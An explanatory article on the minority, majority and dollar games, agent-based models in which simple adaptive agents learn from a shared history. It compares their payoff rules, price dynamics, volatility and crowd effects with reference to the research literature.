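# The Minority Game, the Majority Game and the Dollar Game: How Payoffs Shape Agents That Learn from a Shared Signal

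## Agents, strategies and the signal they share

The minority game, the majority game and the dollar game are mathematical models of a crowd that learns. In each round, a large number of agents choose between two actions, usually interpreted as buying and selling one unit of an asset. The agents are short computer programs. Each has a few fixed rules and follows the one with the best record so far. The only information it receives about the other agents is which way the crowd went in the last few rounds. Physicists and economists study these models because people face a similar situation in markets, on roads and when using other shared resources, where the best choice depends on what everybody else does and everybody else is learning from the same past.

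In *Illusory versus Genuine Control in Agent-Based Games*, Satinover and Sornette (2008) use the same model for all three games and change only the payoff. The minority game rewards an agent for opposing the crowd, the majority game for joining it, and the dollar game for having acted one round earlier in the direction the crowd now takes. Most of the shared model comes from the El Farol bar problem.

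### The El Farol problem

The economist Brian Arthur based a decision problem on El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico, that used to have Irish music on Thursday nights. *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) supposes that 100 people decide each week whether to go, and that the evening is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 turn up. They cannot consult one another and know only how many people came in past weeks.

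People cannot work out whether to go by reasoning alone. Suppose every sensible person accepted the same forecasting method. If it predicted a quiet night, all 100 would go, and if it predicted a crowd, nobody would, so the forecast would be wrong either way. Arthur likens this to the Liar's Paradox in *The El Farol Bar Problem*, a later note on his website. A game theorist can still find an equilibrium, in which everyone randomises and forecasts a crowd with probability 0.4. Arthur knew this, but objected that it does not explain how people with ordinary, partial ideas about the bar would reach that equilibrium.

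So he gave his agents ordinary, limited forecasting rules. He wrote several dozen, copied each many times, and dealt every agent a random set of, say, 6, 12 or 23. If 35 people came last week, an agent using the rule "same as last week" predicts 35 and goes to the bar, while an agent using "mirror image of last week around 50" predicts 65 and stays home. Each agent acted on the rule that had been most accurate so far, then updated the record of all its rules once the attendance was known.

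Average attendance settled at 60. About 40% of the rules in use forecast more than 60 and about 60% forecast fewer, although the rules in each group kept changing. Arthur argued that this balance corrects itself. If 70% of the active rules predicted a crowd for a while, only about 30 people would come, rules that forecast numbers near 30 would gain credit, and agents would gradually return to the bar. He conceded that this argument looked hard to make exact. It also requires a reasonable spread of rules, because if every rule predicts fewer than 60, all 100 agents go every week.

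Arthur called this kind of reasoning inductive. An inductive agent keeps several hypotheses, acts on the one with the best record, and drops it when that record goes bad, whereas a deductive agent derives the best action from premises that all agents accept. The inductive agent knows that its hypothesis has worked, but not whether it is correct. Yeung and Zhang (2008) add in *Minority Games* that the agent chooses only among the few rules it has, and the best of these may be far from the best possible rule.

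### What changed in 1997

Three years later, Challet and Zhang, two physicists at the University of Fribourg, simplified the problem into the minority game in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*. They moved the threshold from 60% to one half, which made the two choices symmetric. They made the number of players odd, so that one side is always smaller, and that side wins. They also replaced the attendance figures with a list of which side had won each time, so a rule now names a side instead of forecasting a number.

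Discarding the attendance figures makes the model cruder, but it also removes the need to invent forecasting rules. Arthur had to invent his, so a critic could always ask whether other rules would have behaved differently. When the record consists of bits, all the possible rules can be listed, and Challet and Zhang could draw from the full list at random.

The drawback is that most rules on the list make no sense as ideas about a crowd. Kets (2007) still defends the random draw in *The minority game*, an economist's critique of this literature. When players gain by differing from one another, a rule is good or bad only relative to the rules that others use, so even a senseless rule works if the others' rules lead them to make the opposite choice.

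### A strategy is a table

From here on, an action is +1 for buying and −1 for selling. After each round, the public record gains one bit, which is 1 if buyers outnumbered sellers and 0 if sellers outnumbered buyers. Challet and Zhang recorded the winning side instead, but in a minority game the winning side is the smaller one, so the two records carry the same information. The last m bits are the history, which every agent sees.

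Whether agents share a history seems to matter more than whether that history is real. Yeung and Zhang report a finding by the physicist A. Cavagna that the variance of the crowd's total action in the minority game hardly changes when a random string replaces the real history, as long as all agents receive the same string.

A strategy is a fixed table with one action for each possible history. Here is one for m = 2:

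| History (older bit first) | Last two rounds | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | more sellers, more sellers | −1 (sell) |
| 01 | more sellers, more buyers | +1 (buy) |
| 10 | more buyers, more sellers | +1 (buy) |
| 11 | more buyers, more buyers | −1 (sell) |

An agent using this table buys if the last two outcomes differed and sells if they were the same. The table's shorthand is 0110, its last column read downward with 1 for buy and 0 for sell.

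There are 2^m histories of m bits. A table needs one of two actions for each, which makes 2^(2^m) possible tables, and that number gets out of hand quickly:

| Memory m | Histories, 2^m | Strategies, 2^(2^m) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 5 | 32 | 4,294,967,296 |

At m = 10 it is above 10^300.

### One round of play

Three numbers set the size of a game: N, the number of agents; m, the length of the history they remember; and S, the number of strategies each agent holds. Challet and Zhang's first runs had N = 1001, with m at 6, 8 or 10. Before play starts, each agent draws its S strategies at random and keeps them for the whole game. The agents differ only in this draw. Physicists call randomness that is fixed from the start quenched disorder. All scores begin at zero, and the starting history is arbitrary.

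1. Every agent reads the current history, say 01.
2. Each agent looks up that history in its highest-scoring strategy and takes the action it finds there, a_i(t). If strategies tie for first place, the agent chooses among them at random.
3. The actions add up to the imbalance, A(t) = a_1(t) + a_2(t) + … + a_N(t). With 54 buyers and 47 sellers, A(t) = +7.
4. Each agent rescores all S of its strategies, including those it did not play. Every strategy gains or loses the points that its own action would have earned under the payoff rule of the game.
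5. The history drops its oldest bit and takes on the new one. Since buyers outnumbered sellers, 01 becomes 11.

After the initial draw, the only randomness left in the game is in how ties are broken. Many papers call A(t) the attendance, a term from the El Farol bar problem, and papers about markets call it excess demand.

An agent that always plays its top-scoring strategy is an optimising agent. Kets describes an agent that instead plays each strategy with a probability proportional to exp(β × score). This agent behaves like an optimising agent when β is very large, and chooses among its S strategies with equal probability when β = 0.

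### Virtual score and real gain

The running total in step 4 is a strategy's virtual score, which is what the strategy would have earned had the agent played it in every round. The agent's real gain is what it earns from the actions it actually takes. Moro points out in *The Minority Game*, an introductory guide for physicists, that virtual points serve only to rank the strategies within one agent's own set.

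The virtual score has a built-in error, which Kets illustrates with a minority game of 101 agents. If 50 agents buy and 51 sell, the buyers win. One of the sellers also holds a strategy under which it would have bought, and it credits that strategy with a win. But if this agent had bought, there would have been 51 buyers and 50 sellers, and the buyers would have lost. The error arises because the agent judges its unused strategy against a total that includes its own sale.

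The agent ignores its own impact, the effect of its action on the imbalance A(t) that decides its payoff. Satinover and Sornette call such agents "standard". One agent changing its mind moves A(t) by only 2 and can reverse the result only in the closest rounds. In a minority game, however, ignoring this effect always biases the comparison towards unused strategies that would have chosen the other side, because only the strategy in play is scored with the agent added to its own side.

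### Opposite strategies and the reduced set

The full list of strategies is enormous, but most strategies are nearly duplicates of others. Two tables that differ in a single entry give the same action after every history but one, so agents who use them will mostly choose the same side, as Zhang observes in *Modeling Market Mechanism with Evolutionary Games*. The number of entries in which two tables differ is their Hamming distance. Two strategies are opposite if they differ in every entry, like 0110 and 1001. Whenever one buys, the other sells, so the actions of two agents playing them cancel in A(t). Two strategies are uncorrelated if they differ in exactly half their entries, like 0000 and 0011. They agree half the time if all histories occur equally often.

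How many strategies are there, then, that really differ? Challet and Zhang, in *On the Minority Game*, proved that a set in which every pair is uncorrelated has at most 2^m members. Adding the opposite of each member doubles the set to 2^(m+1), and any two strategies in it are now either uncorrelated or opposite. This is the reduced set. Hart and Johnson, in *Crowd-Anticrowd Theory of Multi-Agent Minority Games*, write it out for m = 2:

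- 0000, 1100, 1010, 0110
- 1111, 0011, 0101, 1001

Each strategy in the second row is the opposite of the one above it. The eight strategies missing from these rows form a second reduced set with the same properties.

Challet and Zhang tested this shortcut by running the minority game with m = 8 and S = 2 and making the agents draw only from the reduced set. Across populations of different sizes, the variance of the crowd's choices was very close to that of the original game. At m = 8 the reduced set has 512 strategies and the full list has about 10^77, so nearly all of the full list is redundant, at least for reproducing the variance.

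The reduced set also shows why the effect of population size depends on the length of the history. The agents hold N × S strategies in total. If that is far more than 2^(m+1), many agents must hold the same or similar strategies and so move together, while hardly any two agents hold related strategies if it is far less. For a given S, the relevant quantity is therefore the information ratio α = 2^m/N, the number of possible histories per agent.

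### From imbalance to price

Nothing so far involves a price. To read the games as markets, modellers usually add one rule:

log return = ln p(t+1) − ln p(t) = A(t)/λ

p is the price and λ is the liquidity. Farmer's *Market force, ecology, and evolution* defines λ as the order size that would multiply the price by e, about 2.72. With λ = 1000, an imbalance of +7 raises the price by roughly 0.7%. The history bits now stand for past rises and falls, so a strategy maps recent price moves to a decision to buy or sell. Jefferies and Johnson consider this natural in *Designing agent-based market models*, since traders who work from charts look at much the same thing.

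Farmer derives the rule by requiring that two orders placed one after the other move the price exactly as far as a single order of their combined size. If an order of size ω multiplies the price by φ(ω), this requirement means that φ(ω₁ + ω₂) = φ(ω₁)φ(ω₂). The only increasing function that satisfies the equation is an exponential, φ(ω) = e^(ω/λ), and taking logarithms gives the rule. The rule also keeps prices positive.

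Evidence from real markets supports the direction of the effect more strongly than its exact form. Andersen and Sornette's *The $-Game*, which introduced the dollar game, cites a study of New York Stock Exchange shares from 1988 to 1998 in which prices tended to rise when buy orders exceeded sell orders and fall when sell orders exceeded buy orders. Farmer and Joshi's *The price dynamics of common trading strategies* treats the linear relation as only a first approximation, and cites several measurements in which the price change grows less than proportionally with order size.

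The rule also assumes a market maker, someone outside the group of agents who takes the other side of every unmatched order and sets the price. Andersen and Sornette make this assumption explicit. Because N is odd, A(t) is never zero, so every round leaves some orders unmatched. With 46 buyers and 55 sellers, for example, nine units have no buyer among the agents, yet the rule sets a price and counts all 55 sales as completed.

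Jefferies, Hart and colleagues (2000), in *From market games to real-world markets*, tried a market without a market maker. An auction balanced supply and demand in every round by setting the price to the money buyers offered divided by the number of units for sale. Under this rule, the price falls to zero in a round with no buyers and becomes infinite in a round with no sellers. Such rounds were rare, but the price swung far too much even without them. A market maker removes this problem by absorbing the excess supply or demand, but its position can grow without limit.

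## How the three games pay agents and score strategies

The payoff of the game decides how many points each strategy gains or loses in step 4 of a round. Satinover and Sornette give agent i these payoffs in round t:

| Game | Payoff | The agent gains if |
|---|---|---|
| Minority | −a_i(t)A(t) | it is on the smaller side |
| Majority | +a_i(t)A(t) | it is on the larger side |
| Dollar | +a_i(t−1)A(t) | its previous action matches the side that is larger now |

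Each payoff is an action multiplied by an imbalance. If A(t) = +7, buyers outnumber sellers by seven. In the minority game, every buyer then loses 7 points and every seller gains 7. The majority game reverses these payoffs. In the dollar game, an agent gains 7 if it bought in the previous round and loses 7 if it sold. Its present action earns or loses points only in the next round.

Satinover and Sornette associate the minority payoff with scarce resources, which can satisfy only a minority, and the majority payoff with a market where the price rises simply because most agents agree to buy. In *Reverse Engineering Financial Markets with Majority and Minority Games using Genetic Algorithms*, Wiesinger, Sornette and Satinover (2010) treat the dollar game as a delayed majority game. They justify the delay by noting that an investment earns its return some time after the decision to invest. They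 also define a delayed minority game, whose payoff is the dollar payoff with the sign reversed.

### The timing of orders and payoffs

Andersen and Sornette write the dollar payoff as a_i(t)A(t+1). This is the same rule, except that t is the round of the action instead of the round of the payment. Under either formula, agents earn points in round 6 for their orders in round 5, and nobody earns anything in round 1.

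The minority and majority formulas assign the same time t to an action and the resulting imbalance A(t), although agents must act before A(t) exists. Andersen and Sornette therefore interpret the minority payoff as −a_i(t−1/2)A(t), with the decision half a step before the result. In *Real payoffs and virtual trading in agent based market models*, Ferreira and Marsili divide the round into three steps. Agents submit orders just before t, the orders add up to A(t) at t, and agents update their scores just after t.

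Timing matters more once there is a price, because under the price rule given earlier, the orders of round t move the price from p(t) to p(t+1) and fill at the new price. A buyer therefore decides after seeing p(t) but pays p(t+1). In Jefferies and Johnson's interpretation of the minority payoff, a buyer gains points if it pays less than p(t), and a seller gains points if it receives more than p(t).

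The majority payoff counts the same price move with the opposite sign, as though a buyer had paid p(t) and then profited from the rise to p(t+1). The dollar payoff instead counts the next move, from p(t+1) to p(t+2), which is the first price change after the buyer owns the asset.

### Five agents over two rounds

Suppose three of five agents buy in round 1 and two sell. In round 2, one seller switches to buying, and the other four agents repeat their actions.

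| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action in round 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | A(1) = +1 |
| Action in round 2 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | A(2) = +3 |
| Minority payoff in round 2 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | +3 | −9 |
| Majority payoff in round 2 | +3 | +3 | +3 | +3 | −3 | +9 |
| Dollar payoff in round 2 | +3 | +3 | +3 | −3 | −3 | +3 |

Agent 1 bought twice. In round 2 it was on the larger side, so it loses 3 points in the minority game and gains 3 in the majority game. It also gains 3 in the dollar game, because it bought in round 1. Agent 5 sold twice, so its payoff is the opposite of agent 1's in every game.

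Agent 4 sold and then bought. In the majority game it earns as much as agent 1, since both bought in round 2. In the dollar game it loses as much as agent 5, since both sold in round 1. Agent 4 bought too late to gain from the buying in round 2, and its payoff from that purchase depends on round 3.

With a starting price of 100 and λ = 100, the price rises to about 101.0 in round 1 and about 104.1 in round 2. Agent 1 bought its first unit at 101.0 and has gained about 3% on it. Agent 4 sold a unit at 101.0, just before the rise, and then bought one at 104.1.

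### From payoffs to virtual scores

The same formulas update the virtual scores, using the action a strategy prescribes instead of the one the agent took. Let a_s(t) be the action that strategy s prescribes for the history of round t. In round t the strategy's score changes by −a_s(t)A(t) in the minority game, by +a_s(t)A(t) in the majority game and by +a_s(t−1)A(t) in the dollar game. A simulation of the dollar game therefore has to store the action each strategy prescribed in the previous round.

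Some papers also divide these changes by N, by √N or by the number of histories, as Yeung and Zhang mention. This doesn't affect an optimising agent, because the ranking of its strategies stays the same. For an agent that chooses with probabilities proportional to exp(β × score), dividing the changes has the same effect as dividing β by the same number.

Suppose that one of the five agents holds three strategies. For the histories of the two rounds, one strategy prescribed buying twice, another selling and then buying, and another selling twice. If all scores start at zero, they stand as follows after round 2:

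| Game | Buy, buy | Sell, buy | Sell, sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | −4 | −2 | +4 |
| Majority | +4 | +2 | −4 |
| Dollar | +3 | −3 | −3 |

In the minority game an optimising agent will now use the strategy that prescribed selling twice. In the majority and dollar games it will use the one that prescribed buying twice. The strategy that prescribed selling and then buying has a positive score in the majority game but is tied for the lowest score in the dollar game.

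The formulas also give the size of the error an agent makes by ignoring its own impact. Suppose agent 1 had sold in both rounds while the others acted as before. The imbalances would have been −1 and +1 instead of +1 and +3. In the minority game, agent 1 would have lost a point and then gained one, for a real gain of zero, whereas the virtual score for selling twice is +4.

One agent's switch changes the imbalance by 2. In a minority game, an unused strategy that prescribed the opposite of the agent's action therefore receives 2 points too many in that round. In a majority game it receives 2 points too few, so the error favours the action the agent is already taking. The dollar game has no such fixed error because it scores the action from the previous round, which is not part of A(t). A different action could still have changed A(t) indirectly, by changing the history that everyone responded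 to.

### What the group earns as a whole

Adding up the minority payoffs of all agents gives

−a_1(t)A(t) − … − a_N(t)A(t) = −A(t) × [a_1(t) + … + a_N(t)] = −A(t)²

because the sum in brackets is A(t) itself. In the majority game the same step gives +A(t)². In the dollar game the brackets contain the actions of the previous round, which add up to A(t−1), so the total is A(t−1)A(t). With imbalances of 1 and 3, these totals are −9, +9 and +3, as in the last column of the five-agent table.

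Since A(t) is never zero, the agents in a minority game together lose at least one point in every round, and those in a majority game together gain at least one. In the dollar game, the group gains only when the imbalance keeps the same sign from one round to the next. If four of the five agents had sold in round 2, A(2) would have been −3 and the group would have lost 3 points.

In the minority game, the volatility σ²/N, which is the variance of the imbalance A(t) divided by the number of agents, equals the average number of points an agent loses per round. This follows from the minority total because buying and selling are symmetric, so A(t) averages zero and its variance is the average of A(t)². The volatility is 1 if all agents toss fair coins, and agents lose less if they split more evenly between the two sides.

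In the dollar game, the sign of the long-run average of A(t)A(t+1) determines whether the group gains or loses, and Ferreira and Marsili use it to tell which of the other two games the dollar game resembles. The dollar payoff a_i(t)A(t+1) usually has the same sign as the majority payoff a_i(t)A(t) if the imbalance tends to keep its sign, and the same sign as the minority payoff if the imbalance tends to reverse. In their simulations of the ordinary dollar game, the average was positive.

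Satinover and Sornette got results consistent with this when they ran all three games with 31 agents, two strategies each, a memory of two rounds and scores that counted only the latest round. An agent received +1 point for a win and −1 for a loss. For one random draw of strategies, the average gain per agent per round was −0.21 in the minority game, +0.43 in the majority game and +0.39 in the dollar game. Dollar agents could earn nearly as much as majority agents only because large imbalances usually kept their sign.

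### Sign payoffs and linear payoffs

The formulas so far are linear, so the points grow in proportion to the imbalance. A sign payoff, also called a step payoff, depends only on whether the agent won. It is −sgn[a_i(t)A(t)] in the minority game, +sgn[a_i(t)A(t)] in the majority game and +sgn[a_i(t−1)A(t)] in the dollar game, where sgn is +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. The group totals become −|A(t)|, +|A(t)| and A(t−1) × sgn[A(t)] respectively, so the group gains or loses in the same rounds as before.

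Challet and Zhang originally gave each winner one point and each loser nothing. On that scale the group's total is the number of winners, which is between 0 and (N−1)/2. Strategies rank the same on both scales, because each score is half the +1/−1 score plus half a point per round. A group "loss" in the minority game is therefore a loss on the +1/−1 scale, where winning and losing count equally.

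Linear payoffs also account for the size of each win or loss. Agent 4 was in the minority in round 1, when the imbalance was 1, and in the majority in round 2, when it was 3. Under the sign payoff of the minority game, it breaks even with one win and one loss. Under the linear payoff, it is 2 points down because it lost in the round with the larger imbalance. Yeung and Zhang say that the linear form matters for mathematical analysis, but the qualitative behaviour of the minority game stays the same.

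*The Minority Game with Variable Payoffs* notes that the original payoff does not favour any particular size of winning minority. Challet and Zhang had already tried a payoff that strongly favours small minorities, in which each winner received N/x − 2 points, rounded to the nearest whole number, where x is the number of winners. With 1001 agents, a lone winner would receive 999 points, while winners in a minority of 401 or more would receive none. The histogram of how many agents chose a given side then had two peaks, as the agents had settled into smaller minorities in which winners received points.

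Satinover and Sornette state that replacing the linear payoff with its sign does not change the dynamics of the minority game. This is roughly true of the volatility, but not of everything else. In *Effects of payoff functions and preference distributions in an adaptive population*, Yang, Ting and Wong (2007) found that the volatility depends on the information ratio α in much the same way under both payoffs. They then gave the strategies random starting scores, so that agents began with different preferences and fewer of them switched strategies at the same time. They measured the spread of these preferences by ρ, the variance of the starting scores divided by N.

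When α was small, a wider spread reduced the volatility under both payoffs. The volatility fell gradually under sign payoffs, in proportion to 1/ρ, but vanished under linear payoffs once ρ passed about 0.16.

The explanation lies in how strongly agents react to a small imbalance. Each time a history recurs, some agents have changed strategy since its last appearance, and their changes push the imbalance back towards zero. Under sign payoffs, the push is equally strong however small the imbalance was, so the crowd keeps overshooting. Under linear payoffs, the push weakens as the imbalance shrinks. For short histories, Yang and colleagues derive that each recurrence multiplies the imbalance after that history by

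1 − √(2/(πρ))

At ρ = 1 this factor is about 0.2, and the imbalance soon dies out. At ρ = 0.1 it is about −1.5, so a small imbalance changes sign and grows at each recurrence. Small imbalances grow when the factor is below −1, which happens when ρ is less than 1/(2π), or about 0.16. With quadratic payoffs, small imbalances die out and large ones grow, so the outcome depends on the starting point.

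### Why Andersen and Sornette delayed the payoff

Andersen and Sornette argue that traders compete to make money, and that being in the minority helps them only at certain moments. Suppose a trader expects the price to rise in this round and fall in the next. The best order is to sell now, because the sale will fill at the peak. The price rises in this round because most agents are buying, so the seller is in the minority. Now suppose the trader expects the price to rise in both rounds. The best order is to buy now, together with the majority, and profit from the second rise. The same reasoning applies to falling prices:

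| Price move in this round | Price move in the next round | Best order now | Side of the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Buy | Majority |
| Up | Down | Sell | Minority |
| Down | Down | Sell | Majority |
| Down | Up | Buy | Minority |

The best order always has the same sign as the next round's price move, which is the sign of A(t+1). The payoff a_i(t)A(t+1) rewards orders with that sign. An ideal strategy would gain the full size of every price change, up or down. Andersen and Sornette call such a strategy a "return rectifier", after the electrical component that makes alternating current flow one way.

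Forecasting is harder in the dollar game than in the other two games. When agents choose their actions in round t, the history reflects imbalances only up to A(t−1). A minority or majority player has to forecast the sign of A(t), whereas a dollar player has to forecast the sign of A(t+1). Andersen and Sornette describe the dollar player's task as predicting two price moves, because a trader needs both to recognise a turning point. The payoff depends only on the later move, so a dollar player can earn points without knowing whether it is in the minority or the majority.

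Jefferies and Johnson derive the same formula from an agent's wealth, which they define as its cash plus the value of its holdings at the current price. Buying a unit at that price exchanges cash for an asset of equal value, so wealth changes only when the price moves, by the number of units held times the price change. The number of units held is the sum of all the agent's filled orders. If only the most recent of these counts, the change in wealth is proportional to a_i(t−1)A(t). The dollar payoff therefore measures the change in wealth from the latest filled order and leaves out gains and losses on older holdings. Challet, in *Inter-pattern speculation*, objects that the payoff is inconsistent, because agents who must act in every round cannot explicitly hold a position and later close it.

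Andersen and Sornette also compared points with wealth in a simulated minority game of 501 agents, each with ten strategies and a memory of ten rounds. An agent could hold only one position at a time, either owning a unit or owing one, and paid no trading costs. The agent with the best minority payoff did consistently badly in wealth, while the agent with the worst did relatively well. They reached a similar conclusion when they let agents open a new position in every round. The comparison covers only these two agents and values their holdings at the current price, which they might not have got if they had tried to sell.

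## What adaptive play does in the minority game

In a minority game, agents that learn from their scores can produce a volatility well above or below the coin-toss level of 1. Savit, Manuca and Riolo (1999), in *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, simulated populations of 11 to 1001 optimising agents with two strategies each. They found that volatility depends on the number of agents N and the memory m only through the information ratio α = 2^m/N. The scores covered every round since the start, and most runs lasted 10,000 rounds.

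### The volatility curve

With 101 agents, the volatility was far above 1 for the shortest memories. It fell as m grew, dropping below 1 by m = 5 and reaching its minimum at m = 6, then rose slowly back towards 1. Populations of other sizes gave curves of the same shape, with the minimum at a different m. When Savit and colleagues plotted the volatility against α instead of m, the curves coincided. For example, 101 agents with m = 5 and 201 agents with m = 6 both have α ≈ 0.32, so their volatility is about the same.

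| Information ratio α (S = 2) | Volatility σ²/N | Typical imbalance σ as N grows at fixed m |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Above 1, roughly proportional to 1/α | Proportional to N |
| About 0.34 | Lowest, well below 1 | – |
| Large | Just below 1 | Proportional to √N |

When σ grows in proportion to N, the excess on the larger side stays a fixed share of the population, but that share shrinks with N when σ grows as √N, as it does for agents who choose by coin toss. At small α the volatility also varied widely between runs with the same N and m, because each run drew new strategies.

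Since m is a whole number, each step in m doubles α, so Savit and colleagues could locate the minimum only roughly, near 0.5. In *The Structure of Adaptive Competition in Minority Games*, Manuca, Li and colleagues tested values in between by merging some pairs of histories that differ only in their oldest bit. A table with 11 rows, for example, counts as m = log₂ 11 ≈ 3.46. This put the minimum at about 0.35, close to the calculated value of 0.3374 reported by Yeung and Zhang. Physicists call this value α_c, the critical point. To keep α at α_c, agents need one more bit of memory each time their number doubles.

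Even at the minimum volatility, the agents divide less evenly than they could. Moro points out that the most even split possible, an imbalance of 1 in every round, would give a volatility of 1/N, or about 0.01 for 101 agents.

Giving each agent more strategies makes the volatility minimum shallower and, according to Yeung and Zhang, moves it to α ≈ 0.34 + (S − 2)/2. If every agent holds every possible strategy, Manuca and colleagues' calculation implies a volatility of (N + 1)/2, or 51 for 101 agents, regardless of memory length.

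### Predictability

Volatility measures how large the imbalances are, but not whether an agent could have foreseen them. For that, physicists use the predictability H:

H = (1/2^m) × Σ ⟨A|μ⟩²

Here μ is a history, ⟨A|μ⟩ is the average imbalance in the rounds that follow it, and the sum runs over all 2^m histories. With m = 1, if the imbalance averages +4 after a 0 and −2 after a 1, then H = (16 + 4)/2 = 10. If the imbalance after each history is +20 half the time and −20 the other half, H is zero although the imbalances are much larger. When all histories are equally frequent, σ² equals H plus the variance of A(t) around its mean for each history, averaged over the histories.

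Yeung and Zhang compare two games of 101 agents, one on each side of α_c. With m = 5 (α ≈ 0.32), each side won about half the time after each of the 32 histories, so the history was nearly useless for prediction. With m = 6 (α ≈ 0.63), the winning frequencies were clearly uneven across the 64 histories. Savit and colleagues likewise found that no agent won significantly more than half its rounds when m was below 6, while some agents did when m was 6 or more.

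H is therefore zero below α_c and positive above it. Physicists call the range below α_c the symmetric phase, because neither side is favoured after any history, and the range above it the asymmetric phase. As α increases, the volatility falls below the coin-toss level slightly before α reaches α_c, which is why the game with m = 5 is unpredictable but still less volatile than coin tossing.

Savit and colleagues also call the symmetric phase "efficient", as economists do when past prices offer no opportunity for profit. Efficiency in this sense does not mean that the agents do well, and for most of this phase they lose more than coin tossers would. The phase is also efficient only with respect to the information that the agents use. In a game with m = 4, strings of four past outcomes had no predictive value, but strings of five did.

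Above α_c, H keeps growing with α even though play becomes more random. Manuca and colleagues explain that at large α the agents choose almost at random between their two strategies, but not between buying and selling. After a given history, about half the agents hold two strategies that prescribe the same action, so their actions are fixed. Buyers and sellers among them seldom balance exactly, which makes one side more likely to win. As α becomes very large, these fixed actions contribute about 1/2 to the volatility, all of it predictable, and the other agents' choices contribute the remaining 1/2. Moro states that H returns to zero in this limit, but that would require the agents' actions to be random, not just their choices of strategy. By m = 11, Manuca and colleagues measured winning frequencies nearly identical to those they calculated for random choices between fixed strategies.

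### Crowds and anticrowds

Johnson, Hart and Hui's *Crowd effects and volatility in a competitive market* counts the agents using each strategy to explain why agents with short memories do so badly. The agents using a strategy R form a crowd, because they all act alike after every history. Those using the opposite strategy R̄ form its anticrowd. Each anticrowd member cancels the action of one crowd member, so a crowd of n_R members and an anticrowd of n_R̄ together add only n_R − n_R̄ to the imbalance, with a sign that depends on the history.

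The reduced set contains 2^m such pairs, and strategies from different pairs are uncorrelated. When A(t) is squared and averaged over equally frequent histories, the products between different pairs therefore cancel, which leaves

σ² ≈ Σ (n_R − n_R̄)²

with one term for each pair. Hart and Johnson divide each term by 4, because they measure the number of agents on one side instead of the imbalance.

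The case of m = 2 shows how the crowds arise. Suppose 101 agents each draw two strategies at random from the eight in the reduced set, and no scores are tied. An agent uses the best strategy if it drew that strategy at least once, which has a probability of 1 − (7/8)² = 15/64. It uses the worst only if it drew it twice, with a probability of 1/64. Opposite strategies have opposite scores, so the best is paired with the worst, the second best with the second worst, and so on:

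| Pair, by rank | Expected crowd | Expected anticrowd | Difference | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st and 8th | 23.7 | 1.6 | 22.1 | 488 |
| 2nd and 7th | 20.5 | 4.7 | 15.8 | 249 |
| 3rd and 6th | 17.4 | 7.9 | 9.5 | 90 |
| 4th and 5th | 14.2 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 10 |

The squares add up to about 837, which gives a volatility of 8.3. Nearly everyone can avoid the worst strategies, so very few agents offset the crowds using the best ones. The same count for longer histories gives a volatility of about 1/(3α), as long as there are still many agents per strategy. This agrees with the 1/α slope of the simulated curve.

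As m grows, fewer agents own one of the top strategies, and more have to use a low-scoring one. The anticrowds grow and cancel more of the crowds' actions. If agents chose their strategies at random, the differences in size between crowds and anticrowds would still produce a volatility of about 1, so a volatility below 1 means that they match more closely than they would by chance. Moro attributes this to the minority payoff. A strategy tends to score badly when many agents use it, and the best way to differ from a crowd is to join its anticrowd. At very large m, hardly any two agents use the same or opposite strategies. About N crowd-anticrowd pairs then contain one agent each, and each pair contributes 1 to σ², so the volatility returns to 1.

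### Why the same history leads to opposite outcomes

Crowd sizes explain how large the imbalances are but not their order. Savit and colleagues followed a single history, such as 01, through its successive appearances and found that this order is very regular at small α.

The first time 01 appears, the agents have no reason to prefer either action and split almost evenly. Suppose slightly fewer than half of them buy, so that buyers win. Every strategy that prescribes buying after 01 gains a point. When 01 appears again, the agents whose two strategies disagree about it, about half of the total, tend to buy. Another quarter buy because both their strategies prescribe it, so about 75% of the agents buy and the sellers win easily. With 101 agents, the imbalance is about +50, compared with a typical value of 10 for agents who toss coins. The strategies that prescribe selling after 01 then gain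 a point, which makes the scores level again, so the third appearance is like the first.

This tendency of an outcome to reverse is called anti-persistence. The agents all react to the same result, and their reaction makes the winning side lose the next time the same history appears. In a full cycle of 2^(m+1) rounds, each history appears twice, and each side wins once after it.

The pattern occurs only if some agents' strategies stay nearly tied until the history returns. About 2^m other histories appear in the meantime, and each can change the gap between an agent's two scores. Manuca and colleagues treat this gap as a random walk, whose typical size after 2^m steps is proportional to √(2^m). The number of agents whose gap is still unchanged is then of order N/√(2^m). These agents determine the outcome only if they outnumber the chance fluctuations among the rest, which are of order √N.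 The condition N/√(2^m) > √N simplifies to 2^m/N < 1. This rough argument suggests that the pattern ends when α is of order 1, and shows why α is the ratio that matters.

In simulations with 101 agents, when m was small, the second outcome in each pair of appearances of a history was almost always the opposite of the first. The probability of a reversal fell to about 0.7 at m = 5 and to about 1/3 at large m. A probability below 1/2 means that the outcome tends to repeat. This happens because some agents have two strategies that agree on what to do after a given history, so they act the same way each time it returns.

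Anti-persistence also means that outcomes can be predictable even when H = 0. Wawrzyniak and Wiślicki (2011), in *Mesoscopic approach to minority games in herd regime*, point out that H = 0 if the outcome alternates each time the same history appears, yet an observer who remembers what followed that history last time can predict the next outcome perfectly. The agents cannot use this rule because their tables are fixed.

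Wawrzyniak and Wiślicki also found that the choice of payoff affects H. At small α, H calculated only from which side won was close to zero under both sign and linear payoffs, but H calculated from the size of the imbalance differed greatly between them. Sign payoffs lead agents to equalise the number of wins on each side, which can still leave a non-zero average imbalance.

Li, Riolo and Savit report in *Evolution in Minority Games I. Games with a Fixed Strategy Space* that the most successful agents in this phase hold two similar strategies, which often prevents them from switching with the crowd. The researchers then added selection by giving new random strategies to half of the agents in the poorest fifth after every 10,000 rounds. With 101 agents, the volatility fell below the coin-toss level even for short memories, and near α_c it fell to about a tenth of that level. The high volatility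 at small α therefore depends on the random draw of strategies as well as on the payoff.

### Real and random histories

A shared random string can replace the real history with little effect on the variance. Cavagna showed this in *Irrelevance of memory in the minority game* by drawing a new string each round for 101 agents and leaving the scoring rule unchanged. This reproduced the whole volatility curve, including its minimum. When each agent received its own random string instead, the volatility stayed at the coin-toss level for every m and S. Crowds form only when agents with the same strategy read the same row of the table, whether or not that row describes real events. Cavagna concluded that forecasting based on an understanding of the past is impossible in the model.

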